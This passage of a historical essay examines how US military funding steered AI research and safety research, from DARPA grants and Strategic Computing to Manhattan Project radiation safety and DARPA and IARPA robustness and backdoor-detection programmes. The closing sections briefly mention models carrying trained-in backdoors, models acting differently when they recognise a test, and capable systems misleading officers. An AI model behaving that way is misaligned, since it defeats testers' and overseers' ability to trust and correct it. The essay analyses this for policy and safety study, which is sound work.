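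In reality supply would not stop completely, because factories in Arizona and elsewhere would keep producing chips, although packaging could delay them. Developers would also learn to get more out of each chip. If the total grew by 20 percent a year, civilians would be back to 100 after one year instead of ten weeks. Some chips would also fail, which is not included in the example.

The Act could do little to shorten the wait. A rated order binds companies in the United States, so it could put the Pentagon first in line at Nvidia or at TSMC's Arizona plants but could not compel a factory in Taiwan. Title III can fund new factories, but they take years to build. In October 2026 Trump invoked the Act to spend $150 million on producing more petrol and diesel, but the oil analyst Tom Kloza pointed out in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* that American refineries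 had no spare capacity and would need months to bring idle units back.

Even without a war, the Pentagon has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure in its 2027 budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is about 6 percent of what the four largest American buyers of AI hardware plan to spend on all their data centres and equipment in 2026. While supply grows, such an order mostly adds to the chipmakers' sales. If supply froze and the order carried a priority rating, chipmakers would have to fill it with chips meant for other buyers.

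AI companies with military contracts would do best, since a contractor can use the rating to buy what the rated work requires. Two developers of equal size could soon have very different amounts of compute, and the one without a military contract would have a strong reason to seek one. Alignment groups outside the companies mostly rent time on other people's chips, and as unrated users they would be among the last served.

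If outside alignment research used one of the 100 units, officials could give it a high rating with little effect on anyone else, as they could with OSRD's laboratories. But a claimant agency would have to request that rating. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests frontier models, is a plausible candidate because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the rating system. The center would have to persuade officials that the work served national defence, and unlike Groves it could hardly threaten to tell the president that the whole effort must stop.

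## How military funding directed AI research after 1960

Long-term military funding took years to change what researchers did, while a priority rating could change a factory's work within days. But the funding reached AI while the field was still forming. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of government support for computing, concludes that DARPA supplied most US public funding for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s.

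The armed forces were already paying for some AI research in the 1950s. The Dartmouth summer workshop of 1956, which launched the field, ran on $7,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation, and companies paid their own staff to attend. But the Air Force had paid for almost all the work on the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw that proved theorems in symbolic logic. In 1957, the Research Laboratory of Electronics, the Rad Lab's military-funded successor, gave John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine to start an AI project at MIT.

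### Broad grants, 1962 to 1969

In 1962 DARPA opened an Information Processing Techniques Office and hired J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist, to run it. Licklider wanted people and computers to solve problems together, with the computers responding immediately. He justified AI to the military as a key to better command-and-control systems, which commanders use to receive information and send orders.

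Most of the office's money went to MIT, Stanford and the Carnegie Institute of Technology, which became Carnegie Mellon University in 1967. AI was often part of larger grants. Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to use one computer at the same time, had $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI, with few specific objectives.

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned but stopped supporting before it was finished, describes an office with a director, a few programme managers and a couple of secretaries. The staff knew the leading researchers personally, approved proposals in weeks or even days, and gave at least three university centres contracts that ran for three years at a time. Newell later recalled that the researchers described their plans only in general terms. Once the grant arrived, he said, "that was our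 money now to go do what we wanted with".

DARPA chose the researchers but mostly let them decide what to work on. They studied problem solving, language, pattern recognition, theorem proving and computer graphics. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) became a fourth centre in 1966 and built a robot called Shakey, which required basic research on planning and machine vision.

The main centres appear to have given up little or nothing in those years. If anyone lost, it was researchers elsewhere. Critics argued that concentrating money in a few places starved other universities of funds and let one set of opinions dominate the field. The office also filled its vacancies from among the people it funded. Licklider apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal alone, although he had helped a former MIT colleague write it, and he later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman found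 little complaint about this at the time, even from researchers outside the circle.

### The Mansfield Amendment and the demand for results

In November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress limited the Defense Department's research money for fiscal year 1970 to projects with a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The provision is known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Senator Mike Mansfield of Montana, who thought the department should leave basic research to civilian agencies. Mansfield then asked GAO, the auditing office of Congress, to check whether the department had complied.

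The amendment allowed basic research that could be connected to a military function, although Roland and Shiman describe it as a ban on basic research. People in AI quickly learned to make that connection. Larry Roberts, who then ran the computing office, recalled that the office stressed the possible impact of AI research in its submissions to Congress and played down the theory. He also had to include more development work to make the whole programme defensible. Congress repealed the amendment the next year, but the Defense Department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. Several of the department's basic programmes in computer science moved to the National Science Foundation.

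Roberts had meanwhile given AI its own budget line, which made it easier to inspect. In 1971 he began a programme on understanding continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, and committed $3 million a year for five years. His advisers persuaded him to lower the target vocabulary from 10,000 words to 1,000, spoken in a quiet room by a few people on a restricted subject. In 1976 a Carnegie Mellon system called HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But nobody had settled the details of the test in advance, and some DARPA managers judged the programme a failure. DARPA ended it without funding the planned second phase.

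George Heilmeier, an electrical engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, went further than Roberts. He asked six questions of every proposal, including what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the intermediate tests would be. He recalled a group of AI researchers telling him that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, which he thought irresponsible. He demanded concrete products and deadlines, and he rejected programmes that he found too vague.

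Basic research's share of the computing office's money fell from about 60 percent at the start of the 1970s to 42 percent in fiscal year 1980, with the rest going to applied research. Researchers gained projects such as a simulated Navy command centre, which could run war games for the Pacific Fleet over a computer network, but lost the speech programme and much of the work on robots. A sceptical British report on AI by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 had criticised robotics in particular, and a panel that the Defense Department set up in response raised some of the same doubts. The cuts most affected SRI, which had committed itself heavily to robots.

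The depth of the cuts is less certain. Roland and Shiman describe turmoil and drastic reductions in speech research, while the National Research Council reports that money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell. Both accounts could be right if the cuts fell mainly on particular projects and smaller centres. The office's total budget also stayed flat under Heilmeier while inflation was high, so even a laboratory with a steady grant could buy less.

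Speech recognition survived the cancellation because companies continued the research. James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, had built a system that relied on the probability that one word would follow another, without the rules of English grammar that most speech researchers then thought a machine needed. The Bakers moved to IBM in 1975, founded Dragon Systems in 1982 and released a successful dictation program in 1997. DARPA paid for the original work and, from 1986, for some of Dragon's research. In between, DARPA's decisions had little effect on the idea's survival because IBM also wanted machines that understood speech.

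### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

In the early 1980s Robert Kahn, the director of the computing office, believed that faster chips, new computer designs and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He wanted to restore support for basic research and give universities modern equipment. President Reagan's increases in military spending helped him, as did Japan's announcement in October 1981 of a ten-year programme to build intelligent "Fifth Generation" computers. The Japanese programme alarmed Congress more than the Soviet Union did, at least in computing.

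DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed services would pay only for products they could recognise. The programme therefore promised each service a machine: an assistant for Air Force pilots, a self-driving vehicle for the Army, and a battle-management system for the Navy. Kahn expected researchers to build a broad base of technology and then see what it made possible, while Cooper expected the promised machines to drive the research. The official 1983 plan included both ideas without settling which should take priority.

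The programme cost about $1 billion. The Defense Department answered a freedom-of-information request from Roland with account records that add up to $1,000,417,775.68. This total is inexact because the records do not distinguish between money committed and money spent, and because funds moved between the budget and secret programmes. A former DARPA manager guessed that these flows roughly cancelled out.

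The National Research Council's figures allow a comparison of federal AI funding early in the programme and four years later.

| Federal funding for AI research, $ million | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research, DARPA | 21.6 | 36 |
| Basic research, other military | 10.5 | 15 |
| Basic research, civilian agencies | 12 | 35 |
| Applied research, DARPA | 56 | 151 |
| Applied research, other military | 0.5 | 27 |
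| Applied research, civilian agencies | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 105.6 | 274 |

The military share of the total was 84 percent in both years, but basic research fell from 42 to 31 percent of the total. DARPA spent two-thirds more on basic AI research than before, while its applied spending nearly tripled. Civilian agencies also nearly tripled their spending on basic research, which made the field somewhat less dependent on the military for its more open-ended work. The budget labels are partly arbitrary, since DARPA booked all of Strategic Computing as applied research, but researchers also noticed the change in style.

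About 60 percent of the programme's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main software and AI contractors were established defence companies. University researchers who joined often had to fit their work to a contractor's vehicle or cockpit. A main aim was a general-purpose expert system, a program that would apply rules collected from specialists to any subject the user chose. Nobody managed to combine the necessary parts. Computer vision, which the Army's vehicle depended on, was also disappointing.

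DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, although the pilot project produced some useful components and Carnegie Mellon kept building its own experimental vehicles. The Navy received two working planning systems. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their 1983 targets. This time DARPA agreed on the tests with researchers in advance and ran them every year with the National Bureau of Standards, so successful methods spread quickly to every group. The yearly tests may also have narrowed the range of methods researchers tried.

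In the mid-1980s, Congress's deficit controls forced cuts across the government. Reagan protected his missile defence programme, so Strategic Computing lost a disproportionate amount. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, withdrew support from expert systems because he saw too little progress. A growing share of the money went to computers that ran thousands of processors at once. By the early 1990s the stated goal had become speed on large scientific calculations such as weather forecasts, and DARPA let the name Strategic Computing disappear. Many AI researchers thus lost ground within a programme that Congress had funded to produce intelligent machines. The AI companies that sold special computers for LISP, the field's main programming language, also collapsed when general-purpose workstations overtook their machines.

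Roland and Shiman conclude that the research followed what was technically possible. DARPA could decide which projects to start and stop, but it could not make computer vision work by setting a deadline for a self-driving vehicle.

### Did the money change the science?

Historians of physics have argued since the 1980s about how military money affected the field, but hardly anyone disputes its scale. According to figures from the historian Paul Forman, cited in *Cold War Classroom* (Kaiser 2020), the military supplied 96 percent of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954.

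Forman argued in 1987 that military funding had changed the content of physics. In his view, physicists had only "the illusion of autonomy" when they thought they were following their own curiosity. Their sponsors wanted new devices and techniques, so the field shifted towards subjects that could supply them, such as lasers and solid-state electronics.

Daniel Kevles disagreed, arguing that physicists helped design the system that paid them, that the military agencies supported a wide range of basic research, and that physicists kept working on problems they considered important for their own reasons. He also doubted that physics has a natural course that a sponsor could divert it from, since physics in every period has depended on somebody's money.

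Later work supports both Kevles and Forman on particular points. Physics Today's *Cold war science* reports that half of the Office of Naval Research's research money went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities, which fits Kevles. It also describes a 2015 article by the historian Benjamin Wilson, who traces nonlinear optics, the study of how very intense light behaves in materials, to hopes in the early 1960s of shooting down missiles with lasers. That fits Forman, since the field began with a military problem. But nonlinear optics might have appeared a few years later anyway, because anyone with a strong laser could have noticed the effects.

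The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody can observe the physics that other sponsors would have funded. AI offers slightly better evidence because DARPA changed its demands several times while the same people kept doing the research.

AI research in the 1960s mostly fit Kevles's account. Newell and his colleagues kept pursuing questions about human thought that they had taken up before DARPA existed. Even after the Mansfield Amendment, some of the change was in the wording of proposals, since a laboratory could describe a theorem prover as useful for command and control. If Forman were entirely right, the research itself should have shifted when DARPA's demands did. Under Heilmeier it partly did, as the speech and robotics groups found, because a laboratory could not run a robotics group without money.

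The difference between generations may explain how Kevles and Forman could both be right. Most founders of AI kept working on basic questions about human and machine intelligence, while some of their students turned to practical problems. Established researchers could keep the same aims, as Kevles claims, while the field moved towards what its sponsors wanted, as Forman claims, because newcomers started where the jobs and grants were. The established researchers could easily have missed this shift because their own aims had not changed.

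Military money probably had its largest effect on the size of the field. IBM had helped start AI research, but by about 1960 an internal report opposed broad support for it. Without DARPA there would probably have been far fewer AI researchers in the 1960s and 1970s.

### How grant calls steer university research

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) looked for the same influence in more recent solicitations, the announcements in which an agency describes the research it hopes to fund and invites proposals. They took 46,175 solicitations issued between late 2007 and late 2023 from a federal database, then kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department. Keeping only those in PDF format left 7,187 documents.

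They used software to search the text, group the yearly versions of the same call, and sort passages into 40 topics, which helped them choose documents to read closely. They did not count how often a feature occurred, and they describe their findings as indicative rather than as a survey of the whole collection.

Researchers found that calls for basic research often mentioned military uses. The Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship's 2024 call invited "blue sky" ideas but required that the work relate to long-term national security needs, and it aimed to train students for the defence workforce. An Army call for basic research on laser sensing, addressed to historically Black colleges, mentioned artillery targeting as a possible use. Applicants therefore have a reason to think about their subject as the military does, but the label "basic" also makes it easier for them not to think about weapons.

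The main evidence for redirection comes from comparing one programme's funding calls over many years. In 2016 the Bush fellowship's call for neuroscience research covered soldiers who lacked sleep or were overloaded with information, and devices to help people recover from brain injuries. Later calls still included information overload, but the rest of the section was for brain research that could inspire new AI. The brain-machine devices were now meant to connect soldiers to AI systems.

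Many funding calls followed a pattern that Widder and colleagues name "one small problem", in which the call praises a method, points out that it fails under realistic conditions, and asks for research to close the gap. A 2021 call, for instance, noted the dramatic success of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error) at games such as chess and Go, but expressed doubt about its value for problems of practical interest. The gap is always between the method and a military setting, so closing it moves the research towards that setting.

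The sponsor also followed academic research at least as much as it led it. In calls for proposals in 2017 and 2018, it criticized the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and in several calls it barred applicants from using it. From about 2020 it treated deep learning as inevitable, though its calls still listed the method's faults. New techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became popular in universities.

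The study by Widder and colleagues shows what officials hoped to fund, but it doesn't show what researchers did with the money. It did not examine the grants themselves, and a scientist can promise a targeting application and then spend three years on theory, much as AI researchers did after 1969. Widder and colleagues also openly criticize military funding, but their quotations are still good evidence of the incentives applicants face.

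### DARPA's share of AI research today

DARPA still funds a wide range of AI work, and has recently sought drones and ground vehicles that adapt to events their designers did not foresee, and systems that combine learning from data with logical rules. In August 2025 it finished the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. That year it also began expMath, a programme on AI that helps mathematicians prove theorems. Other programmes test how reliable military AI remains under attack. Much of this work should continue through 2026, because such programmes usually last several years.

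Contestants in DARPA's Cyber Challenge used models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made available. In the 1960s DARPA bought the computers that AI researchers could not otherwise afford, but its contractors now depend on those companies' computers.

DARPA's entire budget, which covers subjects from biology to spacecraft, is roughly $4 billion a year, less than 2 percent of American private investment in AI in 2025. The Defense Department requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, about as much as the thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give to AI safety in 2026. Private investment pays for much besides research, so the first comparison understates the military's share of research funding, but no reasonable adjustment would bring that share near the 84 percent of federal AI funding that the military provided in the 1980s.

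Roland and Shiman report that the federal government's share of the country's computer research funding fell from about two-thirds in the 1950s to a quarter by the time Heilmeier took over DARPA and 15 percent by 1979. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes the result. Private investors favour products with steady commercial income, so companies build general-purpose AI and the military adapts it afterwards.

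The Defense Department can still influence AI research at universities. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the department, and professors there have few other sponsors of similar size to pay for training doctoral students. DARPA could therefore change what many future AI researchers study, though it could do little to change a frontier developer's plans.

### Peacetime rivalry compared with war

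Rivalry with the Soviet Union, and for a few years with Japan, led the US military to fund AI laboratories and graduate students for decades. This funding built up the field and mostly left researchers in their universities. The Second World War, by contrast, took physicists away from their own subjects within months. The Rad Lab had a working radar in about two months, while Strategic Computing ran for ten years without producing the intelligent machines it had promised, though the radar physicists had a working magnetron to start from.

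However, peacetime funding was partly a product of war. The historian Peter Galison argues in *Physics between War and Peace* that the Second World War affected every part of postwar physics, including the agencies that paid for it. A shooting war can thus redirect science for decades by creating institutions that outlast it.

Kevles emphasised the Korean War as a reason for the growth of military research funding, whereas the Vietnam War weakened that funding. Public anger at the military helped to produce the Mansfield Amendment, and DARPA's inflation-adjusted budget fell steadily from 1970 to 1976. AI researchers lost much of their freedom during the war because Congress distrusted the Defense Department, not because the military needed their help in Vietnam.

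In the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, the military used AI that already existed. Planners moved troops and equipment with a program called DART, which had grown out of Strategic Computing. A former DARPA director claimed that DART alone had justified the agency's entire investment in AI, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The fighting ended too soon to change what AI laboratories were studying.

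## What happened to safety research under military sponsors

Military money affected which questions researchers asked about safety (preventing accidents and unintended harm), as it did in AI. During and after the Second World War, the US government paid for studies of radiation, reactor failure and pilot error. It did not fund research on other dangers until people died or Congress complained. Alignment research is a kind of safety research, so these choices are evidence of how a government at war would treat it.

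### Radiation and the Manhattan Project's doctors

In 1942 physicists at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory were designing reactors to make plutonium, and they expected far more radiation than anyone had worked with before. Doctors knew the danger mainly from radium, which had killed workers who painted it on watch dials. Exposure limits had existed for nearly a decade. But nobody had built a wearable detector or done the health studies behind later limits, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *75 years of science and technology*.

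The laboratory created a health division under Robert Stone, a radiologist who had studied the effects of radiation on people before the war. A group under the physicist Ernest Wollan worked on protecting staff from radiation. People came to call the subject "health physics", a name that the Nuclear Museum traces partly to secrecy.

In March 1943 the Army put a doctor, Stafford Warren, in charge of medical work across the Manhattan Project. According to the official history (1946) of the Manhattan District, the Army organisation that built the bomb, this work was meant to speed the project by protecting its employees' health.

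The doctors set a maximum exposure, or "tolerance level", for each kind of radiation and each poisonous material. Workers at the reactors wore film badges and pocket meters, and managers regularly moved them out of the most radioactive areas. Nobody could measure plutonium inside a living person, so the doctors measured it in urine and estimated how much the body held. In 1946 the Manhattan District concluded that such methods had given the reactor workers complete protection, but it was judging its own programme, and most cancers caused by the radiation would not yet have appeared.

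The doctors had limited power. According to the Nuclear Museum, Stone's division was small and depended on the District for money and permission to do its research. The division also came under pressure to accept the existing dose limits, because construction of the plants had already begun. Compartmentalization led some groups to repeat each other's work. The medical organisation at Chicago had about 90 staff at its largest. By mid-1946 the Army had spent $2.8 million on clinics, dentists and public health at Oak Ridge, out of about $2 billion for the whole project. The cost of the health research is unknown, because the accounts combined it with other research at the same universities.

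To interpret the urine test reliably, doctors experimented on people who had nothing to do with the bomb. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors connected with the Manhattan Project injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients and measured how much they excreted. Most of the patients did not know what they were receiving. The Department of Energy's *DOE Roadmap*, a guide to the surviving records, acknowledges that the project experimented on people as part of its mission to build the bomb. The injections were safety research that could benefit plutonium workers, but the sponsor gave little weight to the patients' safety.

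### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos needed to know how much plutonium would start a chain reaction. They placed metal blocks by hand around a plutonium core to reflect escaping neutrons back into it, and stopped when their instruments showed that a reaction was close. They joked that they were "tickling the dragon's tail" because they knew that one block too many would release a burst of radiation.

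On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian dropped a block onto a plutonium core at Los Alamos, and he died of radiation sickness 25 days later. The laboratory reviewed its rules but still allowed people to work by hand. On 21 May 1946, Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold up half of a beryllium shell over the same core when the screwdriver slipped. He died nine days later. The laboratory moved such experiments to remotely controlled machines only after this second accident.

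Los Alamos had the money and knowledge to run the experiments by remote control. Workers at Hanford, in Washington State, were already processing radioactive fuel that way behind thick concrete walls, and a smaller setup at Los Alamos would have cost little by the project's standards. Wartime hurry only partly explains the accidents, since Japan had announced its surrender before either one. The experimenters had probably grown used to the risk while the work was urgent, and nobody outside their group had both the authority and the expertise to stop them.

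About 25 young men at Los Alamos, most of them science students whom the Army had drafted, took in large amounts of plutonium while processing it in 1944 and 1945. Doctors were still following their health 27 years later.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might set the air on fire. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if it became hot enough, nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release energy that heated the air around them. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, as later recalling that he thought it "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take such a chance. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Teller took his concern to Hans Bethe and other physicists, who concluded that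 it could not happen.

A report that Teller and two colleagues wrote in 1946 sets out the argument. A fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it:

energy from fusion per second > energy lost as radiation per second

The main energy loss is the radiation that electrons give off as they swerve past nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists made worst-case assumptions, such as that any two nuclei that touched would react. The losses were still larger than the gains at every temperature they considered.

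The safety margin narrowed as the temperature rose, so the physicists also worked out what it would take to reach the most dangerous temperatures. A fire would have to start in a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. To heat that much air, a fission bomb would have to burn more than a thousand tons of fuel with perfect efficiency, whereas the Hiroshima bomb fissioned less than a kilogram. They still called for further work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

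In this case, the sponsor paid for research that could have ended the project. The research cost very little, since it took a few theorists already on the payroll, and the danger threatened the sponsor as much as anyone else.

Los Alamos also studied dangers to people far from any battlefield. The 1946 report mentioned that radioactive contamination of the air might be a worldwide catastrophe even if the fire went out. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, estimated how many bombs it would take to pollute the atmosphere. This calculation was also inexpensive, and the people at risk could not read it because it was secret.

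### Spare capacity at Hanford

The Hanford reactors that made plutonium for the bomb were large blocks of graphite with aluminium tubes running through them. Water flowed through the tubes to cool the uranium fuel inside. The aluminium and water absorbed neutrons that the chain reaction needed, so the designers had very few neutrons to spare.

Eugene Wigner's group at Chicago designed a reactor with 1,500 tubes. Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalls that Compton had told him and Wigner to use no more than 200 tons of uranium, which was scarce in the spring of 1942. More was available by the time DuPont took over the work. DuPont raised the number of tubes to 2,004, although filling them all would take about 50 tons more than Compton's limit.

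It is uncertain who deserves credit for the extra tubes. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist, said that he and the engineer George Graves warned the company's manufacturing director that the smaller reactor would probably fall short of its planned power of 250 megawatts. DuPont changed the design just before the shielding blocks left for Hanford. A letter printed in Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up* credits Hood Worthington, also of DuPont, with ordering the extra third that chemical engineers normally allowed. Weinberg had heard that Enrico Fermi first suggested the larger number and that Graves made the decision. In the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*, a former Hanford worker repeats a story that Fermi thought 1,500 tubes were enough. These are all recollections, but most attribute the decision to the company's engineers.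 Some scientists complained of DuPont's "excessive caution", according to *The Manhattan Project*.

The first large reactor started on 26 September 1944 and shut itself down the next day because of xenon-135, a gas that forms as other fission products decay. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons about 70 times as readily as anything physicists then knew of. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, had worried that such a substance might exist, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, but nobody had predicted one this strong.

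Earlier reactors had shown no sign of it because they ran at much lower power. Once a reactor has run steadily for a day or two, the amount of xenon in it is roughly:

xenon = (xenon produced per second) ÷ (decay rate + rate at which neutrons destroy it)

At low power, neutrons destroy almost none of the xenon, so the amount rises with the power. At high power, production and destruction both increase, so the amount levels off, which is why a limited reserve of fuel could compensate for it. Operators loaded more of the spare tubes until the reactor ran steadily. According to the letter in Physics Today, this took about 1,950 tubes, so the margin was barely large enough. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day.

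Babcock was certain the reactor could not have met its target of 250 grams of plutonium a day without the added fuel. The Army paid for this safety margin, but the idea came from engineers who expected large machines to go wrong in ways they could not foresee. Some risks that worry alignment researchers are similar, because they might appear only in systems more capable than any yet tested.

### Pilot errors and the design of cockpits

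During World War II, B-17 bombers kept crashing while landing or taxiing even though they were working properly and had trained crews. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist at the Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory in Ohio, saw that the flap and landing-gear controls were side by side and almost identical. Tired pilots who meant to raise the flaps were retracting the wheels. Pilots of the C-47 transport plane, where the two controls were further apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake. Chapanis put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever and a wedge shape on the flap lever so that pilots could tell them apart by touch. Walsh (2022) reports in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, an article for an Air Force publication, that this almost eliminated the confusion, but gives no crash figures.

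The military had mostly asked psychologists to choose and train people for equipment that already existed. The new approach was to measure what people can and cannot do and design the equipment accordingly. Fitts (1947) called it "engineering psychology" in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, and it grew into the field now called human factors engineering. Fitts credited psychologists from the NDRC with helping to convince the Army Air Forces that the research was worthwhile. The laboratory's psychology branch opened only in July 1945, and much of its staff arrived when other wartime research units closed.

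The branch promised pilots anonymity and collected their accounts of mistakes through interviews and written reports. One study covered 460 errors in using controls. *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (Fitts and Jones, 1947) covered 270 errors in reading instruments. The most common single mistake, 13 percent of the total, was misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. The altimeter had several pointers that pilots had to combine into one number. In another 17 percent, pilots read an instrument the wrong way round, for example thinking the plane was banking left when it was banking right, and then made things worse when they tried to correct.

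Both beginners and experienced pilots made errors, and Fitts and Jones concluded that better instruments could prevent most of them. Their evidence is incomplete because a mistake that killed the pilot went unreported unless someone else had seen it. The percentages therefore show which errors people survived and remembered, and can't show how often each one happened.

The military had a clear reason to fund this research, because crashes destroyed planes and sometimes killed their crews. The stated purpose of the instrument study was to improve pilots' efficiency and reduce accidents. Civilian aviation also benefited. The researchers sent their report to airlines, aircraft makers and the pilots' union, and civilian planes got levers with different shapes.

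### Locks on nuclear weapons

By the late 1950s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for its allies' aircraft to carry in a war. American custody sometimes consisted of one sentry beside a loaded plane. In 1958 Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, recommended putting coded locks on the weapons. The armed services were in no hurry to adopt them, because a lock might jam or the code might not arrive in time, and officers most fear a weapon that fails to work when ordered.

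Members of Congress who toured the European bases at the end of 1960 were alarmed by what they saw. The weapons laboratories already had a design for a lock on nuclear weapons, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in Europe. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, resisted them for years, and the Navy kept its submarine missiles without them throughout the Cold War. Developing the lock was easier than getting officers to use it. They resisted because it protected the public, and the president's authority, against mistakes or disobedience within the armed forces.

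### Which safety work sponsors pay for

In most of these cases, the military sponsor paid for safety when an accident would have delayed the weapon or stopped it from working. Sick workers would have slowed the plutonium plants, a stalled reactor would have delayed the bomb, and crashed bombers could not fly missions. Sponsors had no such reason to protect the patients who were injected with plutonium, because harm to them would not have affected the weapons.

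The rule has exceptions. Los Alamos let people handle plutonium cores by hand even though an accident could kill experts it needed. The Manhattan Project funded research into whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, although the answer might have stopped the work. The US government eventually installed locks on its nuclear weapons that made them slightly less ready for use.

Military sponsors respond quickly to a safety problem when a failure would be obvious and would hurt them soon. They also accept studies that a few theorists can finish in a short time, no matter who is in danger. They have paid for expensive protection for outsiders, or against misuse by their own people, only under pressure from someone with power over the military. Los Alamos fits this pattern only partly. Its accidents were obvious and harmed the project, but it stopped doing criticality experiments by hand only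 after a second death.

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis, suggested a reason for this pattern. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) report his observation that military organisations and autocratic governments mainly consider how a risk would affect their own survival or welfare, while democracies also count the harm to each person. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people and a design target of 0.1. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that legislators and regulators should set such limits for military AI too. They fear that talk of an arms race with China is letting AI companies choose the limits themselves.

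This account relies on a few American cases, which people remember partly because something went wrong or nearly did. Safety proposals that sponsors turned down have left fewer records.

### What the military pays for in AI safety

The US government has long paid for research that fits the rule. In 2019 DARPA began Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on "adversarial examples", which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool an AI system. For example, a sticker can make an image classifier misread a road sign, and an enemy could use the same trick to hide a tank. The programme's researchers published their test platform and much of their software, so civilian laboratories could use them too.

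Another DARPA programme, Explainable AI, ran from 2017 to 2021 and paid for systems that could give users reasons for their decisions, so that a soldier or analyst would know when to trust them. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, started a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone has trained into a model and that appear only in response to a particular trigger. More recent DARPA work includes AI Quantified, which seeks mathematical guarantees of when an AI system will perform as expected, and SABER, which tests the security of AI systems that the military might use in battle.

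These programmes address failures that would hurt the military: an enemy fools the system, the system breaks down in unfamiliar conditions, or its user trusts it too much. This work overlaps with alignment research, and some methods for finding a planted backdoor might also help find a goal that a model acquired by accident. But the sponsors chose the programmes because of threats from enemies, and they had little reason to ask whether a highly capable system might mislead the officers using it.

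### The renamed institutes

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. In June the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The center's new tasks included looking for backdoors and other weaknesses in foreign AI models.

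Both changes shifted the institutes' focus towards threats from enemies and criminals, as the rule would predict for a government that expects conflict. Alignment research fared differently in the two countries. UK AISI launched its Alignment Project five months after its name changed, and later funded work on subjects with little direct connection to war, such as the mathematics of training. The new name may have protected this work, since ministers find spending on security easier to defend. The American center kept its role in testing frontier models but has no comparable programme of alignment grants. An institute's name alone is therefore weak evidence of its priorities, and its grants and staff are better evidence.

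### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) stated its priorities much more clearly in an AI strategy that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, sent to senior officials on 9 January. It asked them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, and officials sometimes use the word to mean agreement between offices. But the sentence is about how fast to deploy AI, so the word probably has the meaning AI researchers give it.

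The instructions around that sentence are a better guide to what would happen to safety work. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that slow down new technology. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The department wants to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and will favor suppliers that can meet this deadline when awarding contracts. Officials are to judge risks "as if we were at war".

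In thirty days, testers could check whether a model answers military questions correctly and resists known attacks, but they would find it much harder to establish how it behaves in rare situations or whether it acts differently when it recognises a test. The strategy also bases future funding mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how it affects missions. A system that worked well almost every day but failed disastrously once a year would score well until it failed.

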